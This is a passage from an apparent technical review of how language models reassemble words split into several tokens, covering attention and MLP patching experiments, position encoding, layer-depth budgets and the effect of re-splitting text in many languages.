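Kaplan and colleagues propose that, in detokenization, attention first collects information from the earlier pieces and the MLPs then retrieve the word. To examine the first step, they measured attention in 5,571 two-token words. In layers 1 and 2, the second token attended to the first much more strongly than single-token words attended to the word before them. From layer 3 to layer 17, it attended to the first token less strongly. The model seems to collect information from the earlier pieces in the first layers and attend to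 them much less afterward.

Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models*, showed that part of this behaviour is visible in a model's weights without running it on any text. They studied the first attention layer of the 12-layer GPT-2, where the input at each position is simply a token vector $e$ plus a position vector $p$, divided by a scaling factor $\sigma$. A head's score for attending from position $i$ to an earlier position $j$ is

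$$s_{ij} = \frac{(e_i + p_i)\,W\,(e_j + p_j)^\top}{\sigma_i\,\sigma_j} + \frac{b\,(e_j + p_j)^\top}{\sigma_j}$$

where training has fixed the matrix $W$ and the vector $b$. The softmax function then turns the scores into attention weights. Multiplying out the brackets gives six terms, and two groups of them help to explain how the model joins words.

The term $e_i W e_j^\top$ measures how strongly one token attends to another because of the two tokens' identities. Kamoda and colleagues fixed the later token as "iens" and computed the term for all 50,257 vocabulary entries. In head 7, "sap" and "Al" scored highest, which give "sapiens" and "Aliens". To test whether this pattern holds more widely, they compared each head's scores with the frequency of token pairs in a large collection of web text. They measured the match by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive case scores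 higher than a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Head 7 reached 0.88, while head 1, which mainly links a token to other copies of itself, reached 0.40.

The terms $p_i W p_j^\top$ and $b\,p_j^\top$ depend on position. Together they favour nearby tokens, although this preference is not built into GPT-2's design. A head that also favours attending from "iens" to "sap" will tend to attend to a "sap" shortly before "iens", as it must to join the two pieces into "sapiens".

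This analysis explains which positions the first layer tends to attend to, but not how the model forms the word. The preference for nearby tokens switches off for single-token words, which need no joining, but Kamoda and colleagues could not find what causes this. The method also relies on the position vectors that GPT-2 adds to its input, and most newer models don't add such vectors.

### Measuring whether a word has come together

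To find out which components join a word's pieces, researchers need a way to tell when the joining has succeeded. *Inside the LLM Word Factory* (Busigin and Pinter, 2026) does this by comparing a split word with the same word left whole. Llama-2-7B's tokenizer encodes "table" as a single token, but the model can also receive it as "ta" plus "ble". The version the tokenizer produces is called the canonical tokenization, and the split version is non-canonical.

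Their measure, canonicity, is the cosine similarity between two states near the end of the network:

$$\text{canonicity} = \cos\left(r^{\text{split}}_{n-2},\ r^{\text{intact}}_{n-2}\right)$$

Here $n$ is the number of layers, $r^{\text{split}}$ is the residual stream at the last piece of the split word, and $r^{\text{intact}}$ is the residual stream at the single token. For Llama-2-7B, $n-2$ is layer 30, the second-to-last layer. The last layer is a worse place to measure because it reshapes the state to predict the next token. A canonicity of 1 means the two states point in the same direction.

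Canonicity predicts the model's behaviour well. In the fifth of splits with the highest canonicity, the model's most likely next token was the same as after the intact word 78% of the time, compared with 24% in the lowest fifth. The table shows four words for which two splits had very different results.

| Word | Better split | Canonicity | Worse split | Canonicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| shown | sh + own | 0.96 | show + n | 0.29 |
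| median | med + ian | 0.92 | media + n | 0.26 |
| gender | g + ender | 0.98 | ge + nder | 0.36 |
| cried | c + ried | 0.92 | cr + ied | 0.29 |

When "shown" was split into "show" and "n", the model's top prediction was "ights", as though the "n" had begun the word "nights". A linguist would prefer this split, since "shown" consists of "show" and an ending, but a morphologically correct boundary doesn't guarantee that the model will join the pieces. Kaplan and colleagues had much better results with endings such as "ing", recovering the whole word for about 85% of words like "eating". A final piece may be a particular problem when it is a single letter that could begin many other words.

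Busigin and Pinter point out that canonicity compares the model only with itself. A split word could reach a useful representation that differs from the intact one, and the measure would still count it as a partial failure. The measure also works only for words that have their own token, because it needs an intact form for comparison. All the words tested were English, and in normal use the tokenizer would not have split any of them. By contrast, when the tokenizer always splits an Odia word in the same way, the model has no intact form to match, but that exact sequence of tokens appeared in its training data.

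### Separating the work of attention and the MLP

To separate the two components, Busigin and Pinter built pairs of split words in which the model rebuilt one word well and the other badly. In one set, the words shared their last token. "Poor", split into "po" and "or", had a canonicity of 0.91, while "error", split into "err" and "or", had 0.48. The vectors at "or" start out identical in both words, so any later difference between them must come from the first token, and only attention can carry it there.

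In the other set, the words in each pair shared their first token. "Folder" ("fo" + "lder") reached 0.94, while "food" ("fo" + "od") reached 0.51. Attention can draw on the same first token in both words, so the difference must depend on how the model processes the second token. There were more than 6,000 pairs of each kind.

They then used activation patching. They copied the output of one component from the successful word into the run on the failed word, always at the second token, and let the model finish. If the component carries the word's identity, the run on "error" should end up with a state that resembles "poor". They expressed the effect as

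$$\text{gap closed} = \frac{c_{\text{patched}} - c_{\text{failed}}}{c_{\text{successful}} - c_{\text{failed}}}$$

where each $c$ is the similarity to the intact form of the successful word ("poor", in this example).

When the first tokens differed, copying the attention output of Layer 1 (the model's second layer, since layers count from zero) closed 53% of the gap, more than copying any other single component. Patching before Layer 1 had no effect. The Layer 1 patch also changed the model's predictions. Its top next token matched the one for the successful word's intact form in 27.6% of cases, up from 3.5%. Copying from an unrelated word raised the figure only to 3.9%.

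Attention also carries information between ordinary words, so Busigin and Pinter repeated the experiment with pairs such as "the cat" and "a cat". Under a measure that suits both cases, the patch closed 6.2% of the gap for these phrases and 50.8% for split words. Layer 1 attention therefore plays a role in both cases, but its effect is about eight times as large for split words.

When the second tokens differed, the results reversed. Copying Layer 1 attention closed 1% of the gap, because it was almost the same in both words. Copying the output of the Layer 1 MLP closed 53%. Attention thus brings information about the first token to the second token's position, where the MLP combines it with the second token.

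Three attention heads in Layer 1 carry much of the signal. Patching head 27 alone closed 17% of the gap, patching heads 24 and 28 together closed 7%, and patching all three closed 39%, so they have more effect together than separately. They do not yet send the whole word. Their output points only very slightly towards the word's own embedding, with an average cosine similarity of 0.053, and the signal depends on which token came first. In words of more than two tokens, the middle tokens also help pass the signal along.

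The MLPs' role is less clear. Kaplan and colleagues describe it as retrieving a stored word. When they applied the logit lens to the MLP outputs, the full word appeared a few layers earlier than in the residual stream. For each word, they then removed the MLP outputs in which the lens had found it, which came from about 5% of the layers. The share of words that the lens could recover fell from 85% to 18%, while removing randomly chosen MLP outputs made little difference.

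This test is partly circular because it uses the lens both to choose what to remove and to measure the damage. A second test avoids this problem by asking the model to name the capital of a country whose name Kaplan and colleagues had split in two. The model answered 88% of these questions correctly. Accuracy fell to 74% when the researchers removed random MLP outputs and to 41% when they removed the outputs carrying the country's name. The model therefore needs these outputs to use the word, not just to make it visible to the lens.

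Busigin and Pinter reject the idea that the MLP looks up a word as a single stored item, because canonicity increased smoothly from 0.78 to 0.95 when they multiplied the Layer 1 MLP's output by a factor rising from 0 to 1. But they scaled the output after the MLP had computed it, and adding a growing fraction of a retrieved vector could also produce a smooth curve. Their disagreement with Kaplan and colleagues may be smaller than it seems, since Kaplan and colleagues already describe the lexicon as "soft", with several vectors contributing to each word and more than one layer able to supply it.

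The experiments also differ on when the word is ready, even for the same model. Busigin and Pinter copied the entire state at the last token, rather than one component's output, and by layer 2 this closed 80% of the gap for two-token words. Patchscopes worked best at layers 5 to 7, and the logit lens at about layer 15. The patching result shows when the last token has received enough information for the later layers to complete the word. The logit lens shows when the state most resembles the word's input embedding, though the model may never require that resemblance. Estimates of how many layers a model uses for detokenization therefore depend heavily on the method.

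### The effect of position encoding

Busigin and Pinter repeated their experiments on twelve models from eight families. In all of them, attention brought in information from the first token and MLPs combined it with information from the last. The number of layers this took varied with how each model represents token order.

GPT-2 and other models with learned absolute positions add to each token a trained vector for its position. Models with rotary positions rotate the vectors that attention compares, by an angle that grows with position, so the comparison reflects the distance between two tokens. A third method, ALiBi, lowers the attention score in proportion to that distance. Busigin and Pinter found that models with rotary positions joined a word's tokens within 1 to 5 layers, while those with learned absolute positions took 5 to 10. The table gives results for eight of the models on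 two-token words whose first tokens differ.

| Model | Layers | Position encoding | Gap closed after Layer 1 | First layer to close 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J-6B | 28 | Rotary | 82.8% | 1 |
| Llama-2-7B | 32 | Rotary | 60.5% | 2 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 26 | Rotary | 51.9% | 2 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 32 | Rotary | 62.2% | 3 |
| BLOOM-7B1 | 30 | ALiBi | 51.0% | 5 |
| GPT-Neo-1.3B | 24 | Learned absolute | 4.0% | 5 |
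| GPT-2 XL | 48 | Learned absolute | 2.3% | 7 |
| OPT-6.7B | 32 | Learned absolute | 15.7% | 10 |

These models differ in more than position encoding, so the comparison can't prove that position encoding is the cause. Still, the other obvious explanations fit less well. Model size, depth and training data vary within both groups. The models with learned absolute positions all use GPT-2's tokenizer, but so does GPT-J, which has rotary positions. GPT-J and GPT-Neo were also trained on the same text, yet GPT-J reached 80% at Layer 1 and GPT-Neo at Layer 5, although GPT-J is several times larger.

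Busigin and Pinter suggest, but haven't tested, that a head with access to relative distance can pick out the preceding token in one step, while a model with absolute positions must first compute which token that is. GPT-2's first layer already attends more to nearby tokens, but this doesn't necessarily contradict their explanation, because favouring nearby tokens is not the same as selecting exactly one.

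In work on over-segmentation, a delay measured in GPT-2 or OPT therefore probably overstates the delay in a model with rotary positions. None of the twelve models is newer than 2024, so the range for current models is uncertain.

### Predicting failure from the early layers

If the early layers do most of the joining, their states should already reveal whether it has worked. Busigin and Pinter tested this by taking the fifth of the splits with the highest canonicity and the fifth with the lowest. At the layer where patching first closed 80% of the gap (Layer 2 in Llama-2-7B), they averaged the states at the last token within each group. The difference between the averages, scaled to length 1, gives a direction:

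$$\hat d = \frac{\mu_{\text{successful}} - \mu_{\text{failed}}}{\lVert \mu_{\text{successful}} - \mu_{\text{failed}} \rVert}$$

The further a new state lies along this direction, the more likely the word is to come together.

On Llama-2-7B, this probe reached an AUROC of 0.94 for isolated words and 0.97 for words in Wikipedia sentences. A direction computed from isolated words still reached 0.91 on different words in sentences, so the direction doesn't just memorise particular words. With shuffled labels, the result fell to chance. Across the twelve models, AUROC ranged from 0.76 to 0.94 for isolated words and from 0.86 to 0.99 in context. Leaving out the middle 60% of the splits removed the hardest cases, which somewhat inflates these figures.

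Busigin and Pinter propose using the probe to warn of a badly joined word before the model finishes its answer. They also suggest judging tokenizers by a model's early-layer states instead of its behaviour. Both uses would be especially valuable for over-segmented languages. But most words in Odia or Burmese have no single-token form to calculate canonicity from, so researchers would first need another way to decide which words the model had joined successfully.

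## How many layers each extra token costs

If a model needs more layers to join more tokens, a heavily split word leaves it less depth for working with the word's meaning. The argument has five steps:

1. A model has $L$ layers, whatever the input.
2. Before the model can use the meaning of a word of $k$ tokens, it has to join them. This takes $d(k)$ layers, and $d(k)$ grows with $k$.
3. The last $o$ layers turn the result into a prediction of the next token.
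4. The number of layers left for working with meaning is therefore $m(k) = L - d(k) - o$.
5. Over-segmented languages have more tokens per word, so $m(k)$ is smaller for them.

If this is right, concept features should appear in later layers when the input is in an over-segmented language. The stage that languages share should also span fewer layers, because it starts later and ends at the same layer. If $d(k)$ doesn't shrink with $L$, the harm should be greatest in shallow models, since losing four layers removes a third of a 12-layer model's depth but only a twentieth of an 80-layer model's.

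The fourth step assumes that the three jobs follow one another without overlapping, which is probably too strict. Researchers can test the second step directly.

### Two to six tokens in Llama-2

Busigin and Pinter extended their patching experiments to English words that they split into as many as six tokens. The words in each pair differed only in their first token, for example "anticipation" ("ant", "ic", "ipa", "tion") and "participation" ("part", "ic", "ipa", "tion"). As with two-token words, they copied the full state at the last token from the successful run into the failed one and recorded the first layer at which this closed 80% of the gap.

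In the 32-layer Llama-2-7B, that was Layer 2 for two tokens, Layer 5 for three or four, and Layer 6 for six. The third token added three layers, and the next three tokens together added one. Busigin and Pinter count layers from zero, so the model had completed 3 layers for two tokens, 6 for three or four, and 7 for six.

Words that differ only in the first token are the hardest to tell apart, because that information has to move furthest to reach the last token. Busigin and Pinter also built 4,609 pairs of three-token words that differed only in the middle token. These reached 80% at Layer 3 instead of Layer 5. The number of layers a word needs therefore depends on how far the distinguishing token is from the last one, as well as on the number of tokens. This may matter for languages that stack suffixes on a stem, because their words carry most of their meaning in the first tokens, furthest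 from where the model assembles the word.

### How middle tokens pass the signal along

Distance matters partly because some of the information travels through the tokens in between. To show this, Busigin and Pinter reversed the experiment by replacing the state at one middle position in the successful run with the state from the failed run. The middle tokens are the same in both words, so these states can differ only in the information they have already received from the first token. If the replacement damages the word at the last position, the last position must have been using that information.

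In five-token words, each middle position mattered for two or three layers, and this window moved about one layer later with each position. The second token had its greatest effect at Layer 2 in both three-token and five-token words, so the timing of the signal's movement along the word doesn't depend on the word's length.

Each extra token requires less than the full layer it would need if this relay were the only route, because the word has several routes at once. Replacing all the middle states together at Layer 2 reduced canonicity, the similarity to the intact word, by 9% in three-token words and 21% in five-token words. In five-token words, this reduction was 1.6 times the sum of the reductions from replacing each state separately, so the routes can partly compensate for one another.

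The middle positions may also hold partly assembled words. Mehta and colleagues tested this with Patchscopes, a method that has a model put an internal vector into words. When "Layla" was split into "L", "ay" and "la", they could read "Lay" at the second token in the first layer and "Layla" at the third token in the fifth layer. They saw the same gradual merging in several languages, including Gujarati, so it isn't limited to English or the Latin script.

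### The cost in deeper and shallower models

The table shows the first layer to close 80% of the gap in eight of the twelve models Busigin and Pinter tested. The last column is that layer's number plus one, to count Layer 0, divided by the model's total number of layers.

| Model | Layers | 2 tokens | 3 tokens | 4 tokens | Share of layers used for 4 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | 16 | 3 | 5 | 6 | 44% |
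| Pythia-410M | 24 | 3 | 5 | 6 | 29% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 32 | 3 | 5 | 6 | 22% |
| Llama-2-7B | 32 | 2 | 5 | 5 | 19% |
| GPT-J-6B | 28 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 21% |
| BLOOM-7B1 | 30 | 5 | 10 | 17 | 60% |
| GPT-Neo-1.3B | 24 | 5 | 8 | 11 | 50% |
| GPT-2 XL | 48 | 7 | 14 | 17 | 38% |

The three Pythia models are the most useful comparison because they share a tokenizer and training data. For each word length, all three needed exactly the same number of layers, although the deepest model has twice as many layers as the shallowest. Joining tokens therefore seems to take a fixed number of layers rather than a fixed share of the model, which supports the prediction that over-segmentation hurts shallow models more.

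Some evidence suggests that this doesn't hold for everything a model does. In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) trained linear maps from the layers of a shallow Qwen model to those of a deeper one. Layers at the same relative depth matched best, as if the deeper model spread the same computation over more layers. If joining tokens spread out in the same way, it would take up no larger a share of the layers in a shallow model than in a deep one. The Pythia results suggest that joining doesn't spread out this way, but they come from one family of models.

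The sharp rise also comes at different points in different models, at the third token in Llama-2 and at the fourth in GPT-J. BLOOM, a multilingual model, needs 12 more layers for four tokens than for two, so an extra token that adds few layers in Llama-2 may add many in another model.

### A worked budget

To use the formula, we need a value for $o$, the number of layers that prepare output. Csordás and colleagues provide a high estimate from the 80-layer Llama 3.1 70B. They skipped a layer at the earlier positions of a text and measured how the predictions at later positions changed. Skipping a layer in the first half had a clear effect, but skipping one in the second half had almost none, except for a few layers at the top. The logit lens predictions also began to approach the model's final prediction around the middle layers. They conclude that the second half mainly refines the prediction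 of the next token.

Their main results use only ten mathematics questions, but the translation experiment by Dumas and colleagues supports the same conclusion. In the 32-layer Llama-2, a state copied from about layer 17 already determined both the concept and the language of the answer. The table therefore uses $o = 16$. It also includes a much lower value, $o = 4$, only to show how much the result depends on $o$.

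| Tokens in the word | Layers used for joining | Layers left if $o = 16$ | Layers left if $o = 4$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 13 | 25 |
| 3 | 6 | 10 | 22 |
| 4 | 6 | 10 | 22 |
| 6 | 7 | 9 | 21 |

A word split into six tokens needs four more layers than a word split into two. Those extra layers take up 31% of the remaining depth if the second half of the model prepares output, but 16% if only the last four layers do. Even in the worse case, the six-token word is ready well before the middle of the model. The budget therefore predicts that the shared stage will start later and be moderately narrower, but will not disappear.

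The slow growth of $d(k)$ weakens the argument more for very long words than for moderately split ones. Three of the four extra layers come with the third token. If Llama-2's pattern holds for other languages, a language with three tokens per word would have most of the delay of one with six. The harm from delay should then rise quickly at first and level off as the number of tokens grows.

### Twelve layers, or ten bytes

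Every model in this experiment had at least 16 layers, so applying the budget to a 12-layer model is an extrapolation. Suppose it needs as many layers as Llama-2 to join tokens and uses half of its layers for output. A two-token word would then leave $12 - 3 - 6 = 3$ layers, a three-token word would leave none, and a six-token word would need one more layer than the model has.

A negative number of layers is impossible, so at least one assumption must be wrong. The same problem arises for BLOOM, which uses 18 of its 30 layers to join four tokens and would have $-3$ left if it spent half its layers on output. BLOOM can process four-token words, so either it prepares output in fewer layers or, more likely, one layer can do more than one job. Harrasse and colleagues found the most multilingual features around layers 5 and 6 of a 12-layer model, at about the point where Llama-2 is finishing a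 three-token word, which also suggests some overlap between jobs. A shallow model probably has fewer layers in which to recover from heavy splitting, but it may still be able to work with the meaning of a three-token word.

The measurements also don't cover a word split into ten bytes. If Llama-2's rise between four and six tokens continued in a straight line, the result for ten tokens would be Layer 8, or nine completed layers. That would leave seven layers for meaning in a 32-layer model with $o = 16$.

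This estimate treats a byte like any other token, although a byte from a Burmese or Odia word may be only a third of a character. The model may first have to join bytes into characters and then characters into a word. If these steps were strictly separate, joining three bytes into a character could take six layers and joining three or four characters into a word another six, leaving four layers. Strict separation is unlikely because "Lay" merges into "Layla" gradually, but these experiments don't show which estimate is closer. A model may also learn frequent byte sequences well enough to join them faster than Llama-2 joins artificial splits, which were rare in its training data.

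### Can attention join all the tokens at once?

Attention can read many positions in parallel, so extra tokens don't obviously need extra layers. In *Transformers Can Represent n-gram Language Models*, Svete and Cotterell (2024) studied models that predict each token from the previous $n-1$. They proved that an idealised transformer, whose attention heads can each focus on exactly one position, can gather those tokens in a single layer with $n-1$ heads. With one head per layer, it can gather them in $n-1$ layers by passing tokens along one position at a time. The timing of Llama-2's relays resembles the second design, but they use few layers per token, which is closer to the first.

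After gathering the tokens, a model must also recognise the sequence. Svete and Cotterell's design does this with a final representation that has one dimension for every possible history. Llama-2's vocabulary of 32,000 entries allows about a billion two-token sequences, but the residual stream of Llama-2-7B has only 4,096 dimensions. A real model therefore needs a method that uses fewer dimensions, and it might merge the pieces in stages.

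If every layer could merge neighbouring pieces in pairs, joining $k$ tokens would take about $\log_2 k$ layers, which means one layer for two tokens, two for four and three for eight. In *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth*, Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024) studied a task with $k$ lookups in a row, where each result determines where to look next. They proved that a transformer of limited width can do this task with about $\log k$ layers, and that it cannot use substantially fewer if a standard conjecture about parallel computation holds. Transformers they trained on the task showed the same threshold. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025) reaches a similar result for deciding whether two points in a network are connected. In its construction, adding two layers doubles the size of the network a transformer can handle.

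These results make slow growth in $d(k)$ unsurprising, but they don't explain the numbers in Llama-2. Joining tokens may be easier than following a chain of lookups, because the pieces are always next to each other. Even for chains, *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* (2025) says that no general minimum depth has been proved for its task. So no theorem requires a model to use six layers to join three tokens. Training can also change how well a model joins tokens. Harrasse and colleagues' model got better at assembling Arabic and German words after fine-tuning.

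### Extra computation and unused layers

Extra tokens also add computation, and the relays show that the model uses some of it. This can make it easier to join the tokens, but it doesn't give the model more layers in which to use the result.

When the model writes a fragmented word, by contrast, it runs all its layers again for each token. Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025), in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, found that the first token of a multi-token answer needed more depth than the others. A long word in the output may therefore need the most depth at its first token, where the model has to choose the word, and less at the later tokens.

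Many models also seem to have more layers than they need. *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (2025) reports that Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters underused their depth regardless of size, training method or task difficulty. Csordás and colleagues likewise found no sign that Llama used more layers for harder questions. If models do have spare layers, losing four might do little harm.

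However, the spare capacity is mostly in the second half of the layers, and the model joins a word's tokens in the first half. The tokens after the word also get most of their information about it in the first half. Unused layers near the output therefore help only if the model can move its work on meaning to later layers and the tokens after the word can still use the result.

Cheng, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup*, tested whether giving the early layers less to do helps. They gave a model a large table called Engram. At each position, the model uses the last two and the last three tokens to look up stored vectors, which it adds to the residual stream with a weight that depends on the context. To motivate the design, they reprint a Patchscopes example that decodes the state at the last token of "Diana, Princess of Wales". The state describes the country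 of Wales in layers 1 and 2, the title of the wife of the Prince of Wales by layer 5, and Diana herself only in layer 6. A table could supply part of this information immediately.

Cheng and colleagues compared an ordinary model with an Engram model. Both had 30 layers and 26.7 billion parameters and were trained on the same data, but the Engram model had fewer MLP parameters to make room for the table. At the last tokens of names, its layer 5 was most similar to about layer 12 of the ordinary model. The Engram model scored 60.4 on MMLU, a test of knowledge, compared with 57.4 for the ordinary model. On BBH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, it scored 55.9 compared with 50.9. Cheng and colleagues attribute the larger gain in reasoning to the layers that the table freed.

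This is the best direct evidence that reducing the early layers' work is useful, but it probably overstates how many layers joining takes. The table covers only two or three tokens at a time, which Llama-2 takes three to six layers to join, yet it moved the representation ahead by about seven layers. Its vectors can also store facts about a name, so the table may do more than join tokens. A second experiment fits the budget argument better. Cheng and colleagues placed a single table at each layer of a 12-layer model in turn. It helped most at the second layer, where it lowered the prediction loss from 1.808 to 1.770, and helped less the deeper they put it. A ready-made representation is apparently most useful before the model has built its own.

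### Late, faint or wrong

The budget argument concerns delay, but a concept can also be weakened, or the model may never join the tokens of its word. The measurements of $d(k)$ cover only how long successful joining takes. They can't show how often these other problems occur, because Busigin and Pinter always copied from a word that the model had rebuilt well.

Models clearly fail on some words. Llama-2, for example, treated the final "n" of "shown" as the start of "nights". More layers may not help in such cases, because the model has started on a different word.

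For at least a third of the candidate words in low-resource languages, Mehta and colleagues found no layer from which they could recover the word, and smaller models did worse. If the models had merely formed these words late, Patchscopes should have found them in a deeper layer. But the test can also miss words that a model has formed, because the model has to follow an instruction to repeat them. For about half of the Gujarati words that they inspected in Qwen3.5-4B, at least one layer produced text from the model's reasoning mode. The true failure rate may therefore be lower, but the result is still evidence that delay isn't the whole problem.

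To answer a two-step question, a model must find an intermediate fact and then use it. *Patchscopes* (2024) inserted the result of the first step into different layers of Vicuna-13B. This worked best at layers 6 to 16 and was ineffective in later layers, probably because the model had already carried out the second step without the inserted result. A word that becomes available too late could go unused in the same way, though the analysis covers only 46 questions.

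*Hopping Too Late* (2024) tried to fix this by copying a state from a later layer back into an earlier one and running the model from there. This "back-patching" corrected some of the model's wrong answers, which suggests that the model had obtained the information, but at too late a layer. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) offers another explanation, that the early layers recalled the fact too weakly and the copied state strengthened it. A successful back-patch alone doesn't show which explanation is right.

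Comparing a fragmented word with an intact version of the same word would separate them better. The table shows what each account predicts.

| Observation | If the concept is delayed | If it is weakened |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity between translations, layer by layer | Same maximum, reached later | Lower maximum, reached at the usual layer |
| Copying the word's own later state into an earlier layer | Restores most of the lost performance | Helps less, because the later state is also faint |
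| Copying the intact word's state into the same layer | Helps in early layers, then makes little difference | Helps in late layers too |
| Adding layers but keeping the tokenizer and data | Reduces the harm | Need not reduce the harm |

The first comparison is the easiest to make but can mislead. If a concept forms so late that the model is already preparing output, translations may never become as similar as usual, and a long delay will look like weakening. The third comparison avoids this problem but needs an intact form of the word, which most Odia or Burmese words lack. The vocabulary expansion method of Mehta and colleagues could supply one by giving a joined word its own entry. But it adds only words that the model can already join, so the test would leave out the words most likely to be weakened.

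## Splitting and joining words differently in a trained model

A researcher can bypass the tokenizer and give a trained model a non-canonical split of a text. *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models* (Jain, Day and Can, 2026) gives the example of "probable" split into "prob" and "able". The language, the text and the model's weights stay the same, so any change in the model's behaviour must come from the split. Typos and paraphrases, which researchers often use to disturb a prompt, change the text as well as the split.

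This test is limited because the model never trained on such input. The test may overstate the harm of fragmentation, because the model is familiar with the usual pieces of an Odia word but not with "prob" plus "able". It may also understate the harm, because most Odia words have no intact form for the model to recover.

Models do learn some tolerance for unfamiliar splits without practising on them. Jain and colleagues tested versions of OLMo-2-7B saved at different points in its training. They gave each version programming tasks in canonical and re-split form and computed how far the split moved the state at the prompt's last token:

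$$x_\ell = h_\ell^{\text{re-split}} - h_\ell^{\text{canonical}}$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the state at layer $\ell$. The average shift shrank during training at every plotted layer except the last, though it never reached zero. The exception may not mean much, because only a normalisation step, which rescales the state, separates the last layer from the one before. The shift was measured at separate layers, but only at the end of a whole prompt, so it doesn't show at which layer the model combined the tokens of any particular word.

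### English words in unfamiliar pieces

In *Broken Tokens?*, Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested three models fine-tuned to follow instructions on 20 English benchmarks. They split each prompt either at random, choosing among all segmentations finer than the tokenizer's usual one, or into single characters. The models generally lost more performance with finer splits. Qwen2.5-7B kept 93.4% of its usual performance with random splits and 90.8% with single characters, Llama-3.1-8B kept 87.7% and 79.4%, and OLMo-2-7B kept 73.1% and 62.0%.

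A different split can also improve a model's performance, even though the model trained only on the canonical one. Llama-3.1-8B chose the right description of a piece of code 82.9% of the time when the code was split into single characters, up from 68.6% with canonical tokens. Its tokenizer groups the digits of long numbers in threes from the left, so 1000000 becomes "100", "000" and "0". Grouping them from the right instead, as "1", "000" and "000", raised its accuracy on ten-digit sums from 36.5% to 70.2%.

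When Zheng and colleagues gave requests in single characters to base models, which have had no instruction training, the models answered with garbled text such as "I aam glade tio hear". But the base version of Llama-3.1-8B could repeat 90.8% of words given in this form, almost as many as the instruction-tuned version (92.0%). Both versions performed close to chance when choosing between a correctly spelled word in single characters and a real misspelling. Zheng and colleagues conclude that both recognise the words but treat them as misspelled. The base model then continues in the same style, while the tuned model has learned to answer fluently whatever the request looks like.

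They tested part of this explanation by training a small base model, Llama-3.2-1B, to follow instructions. After normal training, 79% of the words in its answers to character-split requests were common English words. When they left out the formatting that marks where a request ends and the answer begins, the figure was 7%. This supports the idea that the model has to learn to separate the style of its answer from the style of the request.

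The base model's failure also shows that accuracy is a poor measure of whether a concept has formed. A model can recognise a word from its characters and still write nonsense, because the unusual tokens affect generation as well as comprehension. None of these benchmark scores shows the layer at which the word became available.

### The same test in 27 languages

Zheng and colleagues also ran a small test in Chinese, in which Qwen2.5-7B lost only two to four points on two benchmarks. But splitting Chinese into characters is a mild change, since many Chinese words have only one or two characters. Ghosh and Jyothi ran a broader test in 27 languages, on six tasks covering mathematics, reading comprehension, science, general knowledge and common sense. They re-split the whole question, including any answer options, and averaged the results over five random splits. The table compares their average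 relative losses with those for English.

| Model | Languages | Loss with random splits | Loss with single characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | English | 6.6% | 9.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | English | 12.3% | 20.6% |
| OLMo-2-7B | English | 26.9% | 38.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 27 languages | 23.8% | 41.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 27 languages | 11.4% | 16.1% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 27 languages | 9.9% | 20.9% |

Llama-3.1-8B was tested in both experiments and lost about twice as much across the 27 languages as in English, though this ratio is only approximate because the benchmarks differ. The choice of model matters about as much as the choice of language, since Qwen3-8B lost less across the 27 languages than Llama did in English. Larger models also lost less. On a question-answering task, the loss with random splits fell from 14.6% in the 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 to 10.8% in the 14-billion version.

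Relative losses can understate the damage in languages that a model knows badly. On the four-choice science questions, Qwen3-8B scored 45.6% in Basque with canonical tokens, while guessing would score about 25%. One set of splits lowered the model's score to 41.1%, which is a relative loss of 10% but removes 22% of its margin above chance.

### Does fragmentation predict the loss?

Ghosh and Jyothi report that languages with more tokens per word are more sensitive to re-splitting. To examine the link, they fitted a logistic regression to the science questions in four languages:

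$$\log \frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 C + \beta_2 F$$

Here $p$ is the probability that the model answers a re-split question correctly, $C$ is 1 if it answered the canonical version correctly and 0 otherwise, and $F$ is the number of canonical tokens per word in the question. A negative $\beta_2$ means that re-splitting hurts accuracy more on questions with more fragmented words.

$\beta_2$ was −1.11 in English, −0.97 in Chinese, −0.15 in Italian and −0.14 in Basque. One more token per word therefore lowers the odds of a correct answer by about two thirds in English ($e^{-1.11} \approx 0.33$), but by only 13% in Basque. However, an extra token per word would be a very large increase in fragmentation for an English question.

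This regression compares questions within one language, so it can't show that a model does worse in a language because the tokenizer splits its words more. Heavily split languages often also have less training text, which could make their words harder to recover. Ghosh and Jyothi acknowledge that they haven't separated the effects of vocabulary allocation, resources and training data.

Re-splitting usually makes the input longer, which could itself cause errors. Ghosh and Jyothi therefore repeated the science questions using only splits with almost the same number of tokens as the canonical one. The table shows the results for Qwen3-8B when the new split was at most 5% longer.

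| Language | Canonical accuracy | Re-split, up to 5% longer |
|---|---|---|
| English | 88.0% | 87.9% |
| Chinese | 86.9% | 86.7% |
| French | 80.9% | 81.3% |
| Arabic | 78.3% | 73.0% |
| Hungarian | 78.9% | 71.1% |
| Basque | 45.6% | 41.1% |
| Nepali | 57.6% | 50.8% |

Input length can't explain why Hungarian lost almost eight points while English lost almost nothing. Ghosh and Jyothi conclude that the changed token boundaries cause much of the loss. But average accuracy across the 24 languages in this comparison fell by only 3.6%, compared with 8.5% for unrestricted random splits. A split that adds so few tokens probably also leaves most words unchanged, so the control can't show whether the larger loss comes from the extra length or from altering more words.

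Their one test of internal representations took the final-layer state at each sentence's last token and checked whether the most similar state in another language belonged to the correct translation. Random and character splits lowered the success rate in all three models. Thai was the most sensitive, while Chinese, Japanese and Korean generally lost less. Re-splitting thus affects cross-lingual alignment as well as the written answers. But final-layer states are already used to predict the next token, so the result can't distinguish a concept that formed late from one that was weak throughout.

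### Languages with nothing left to split

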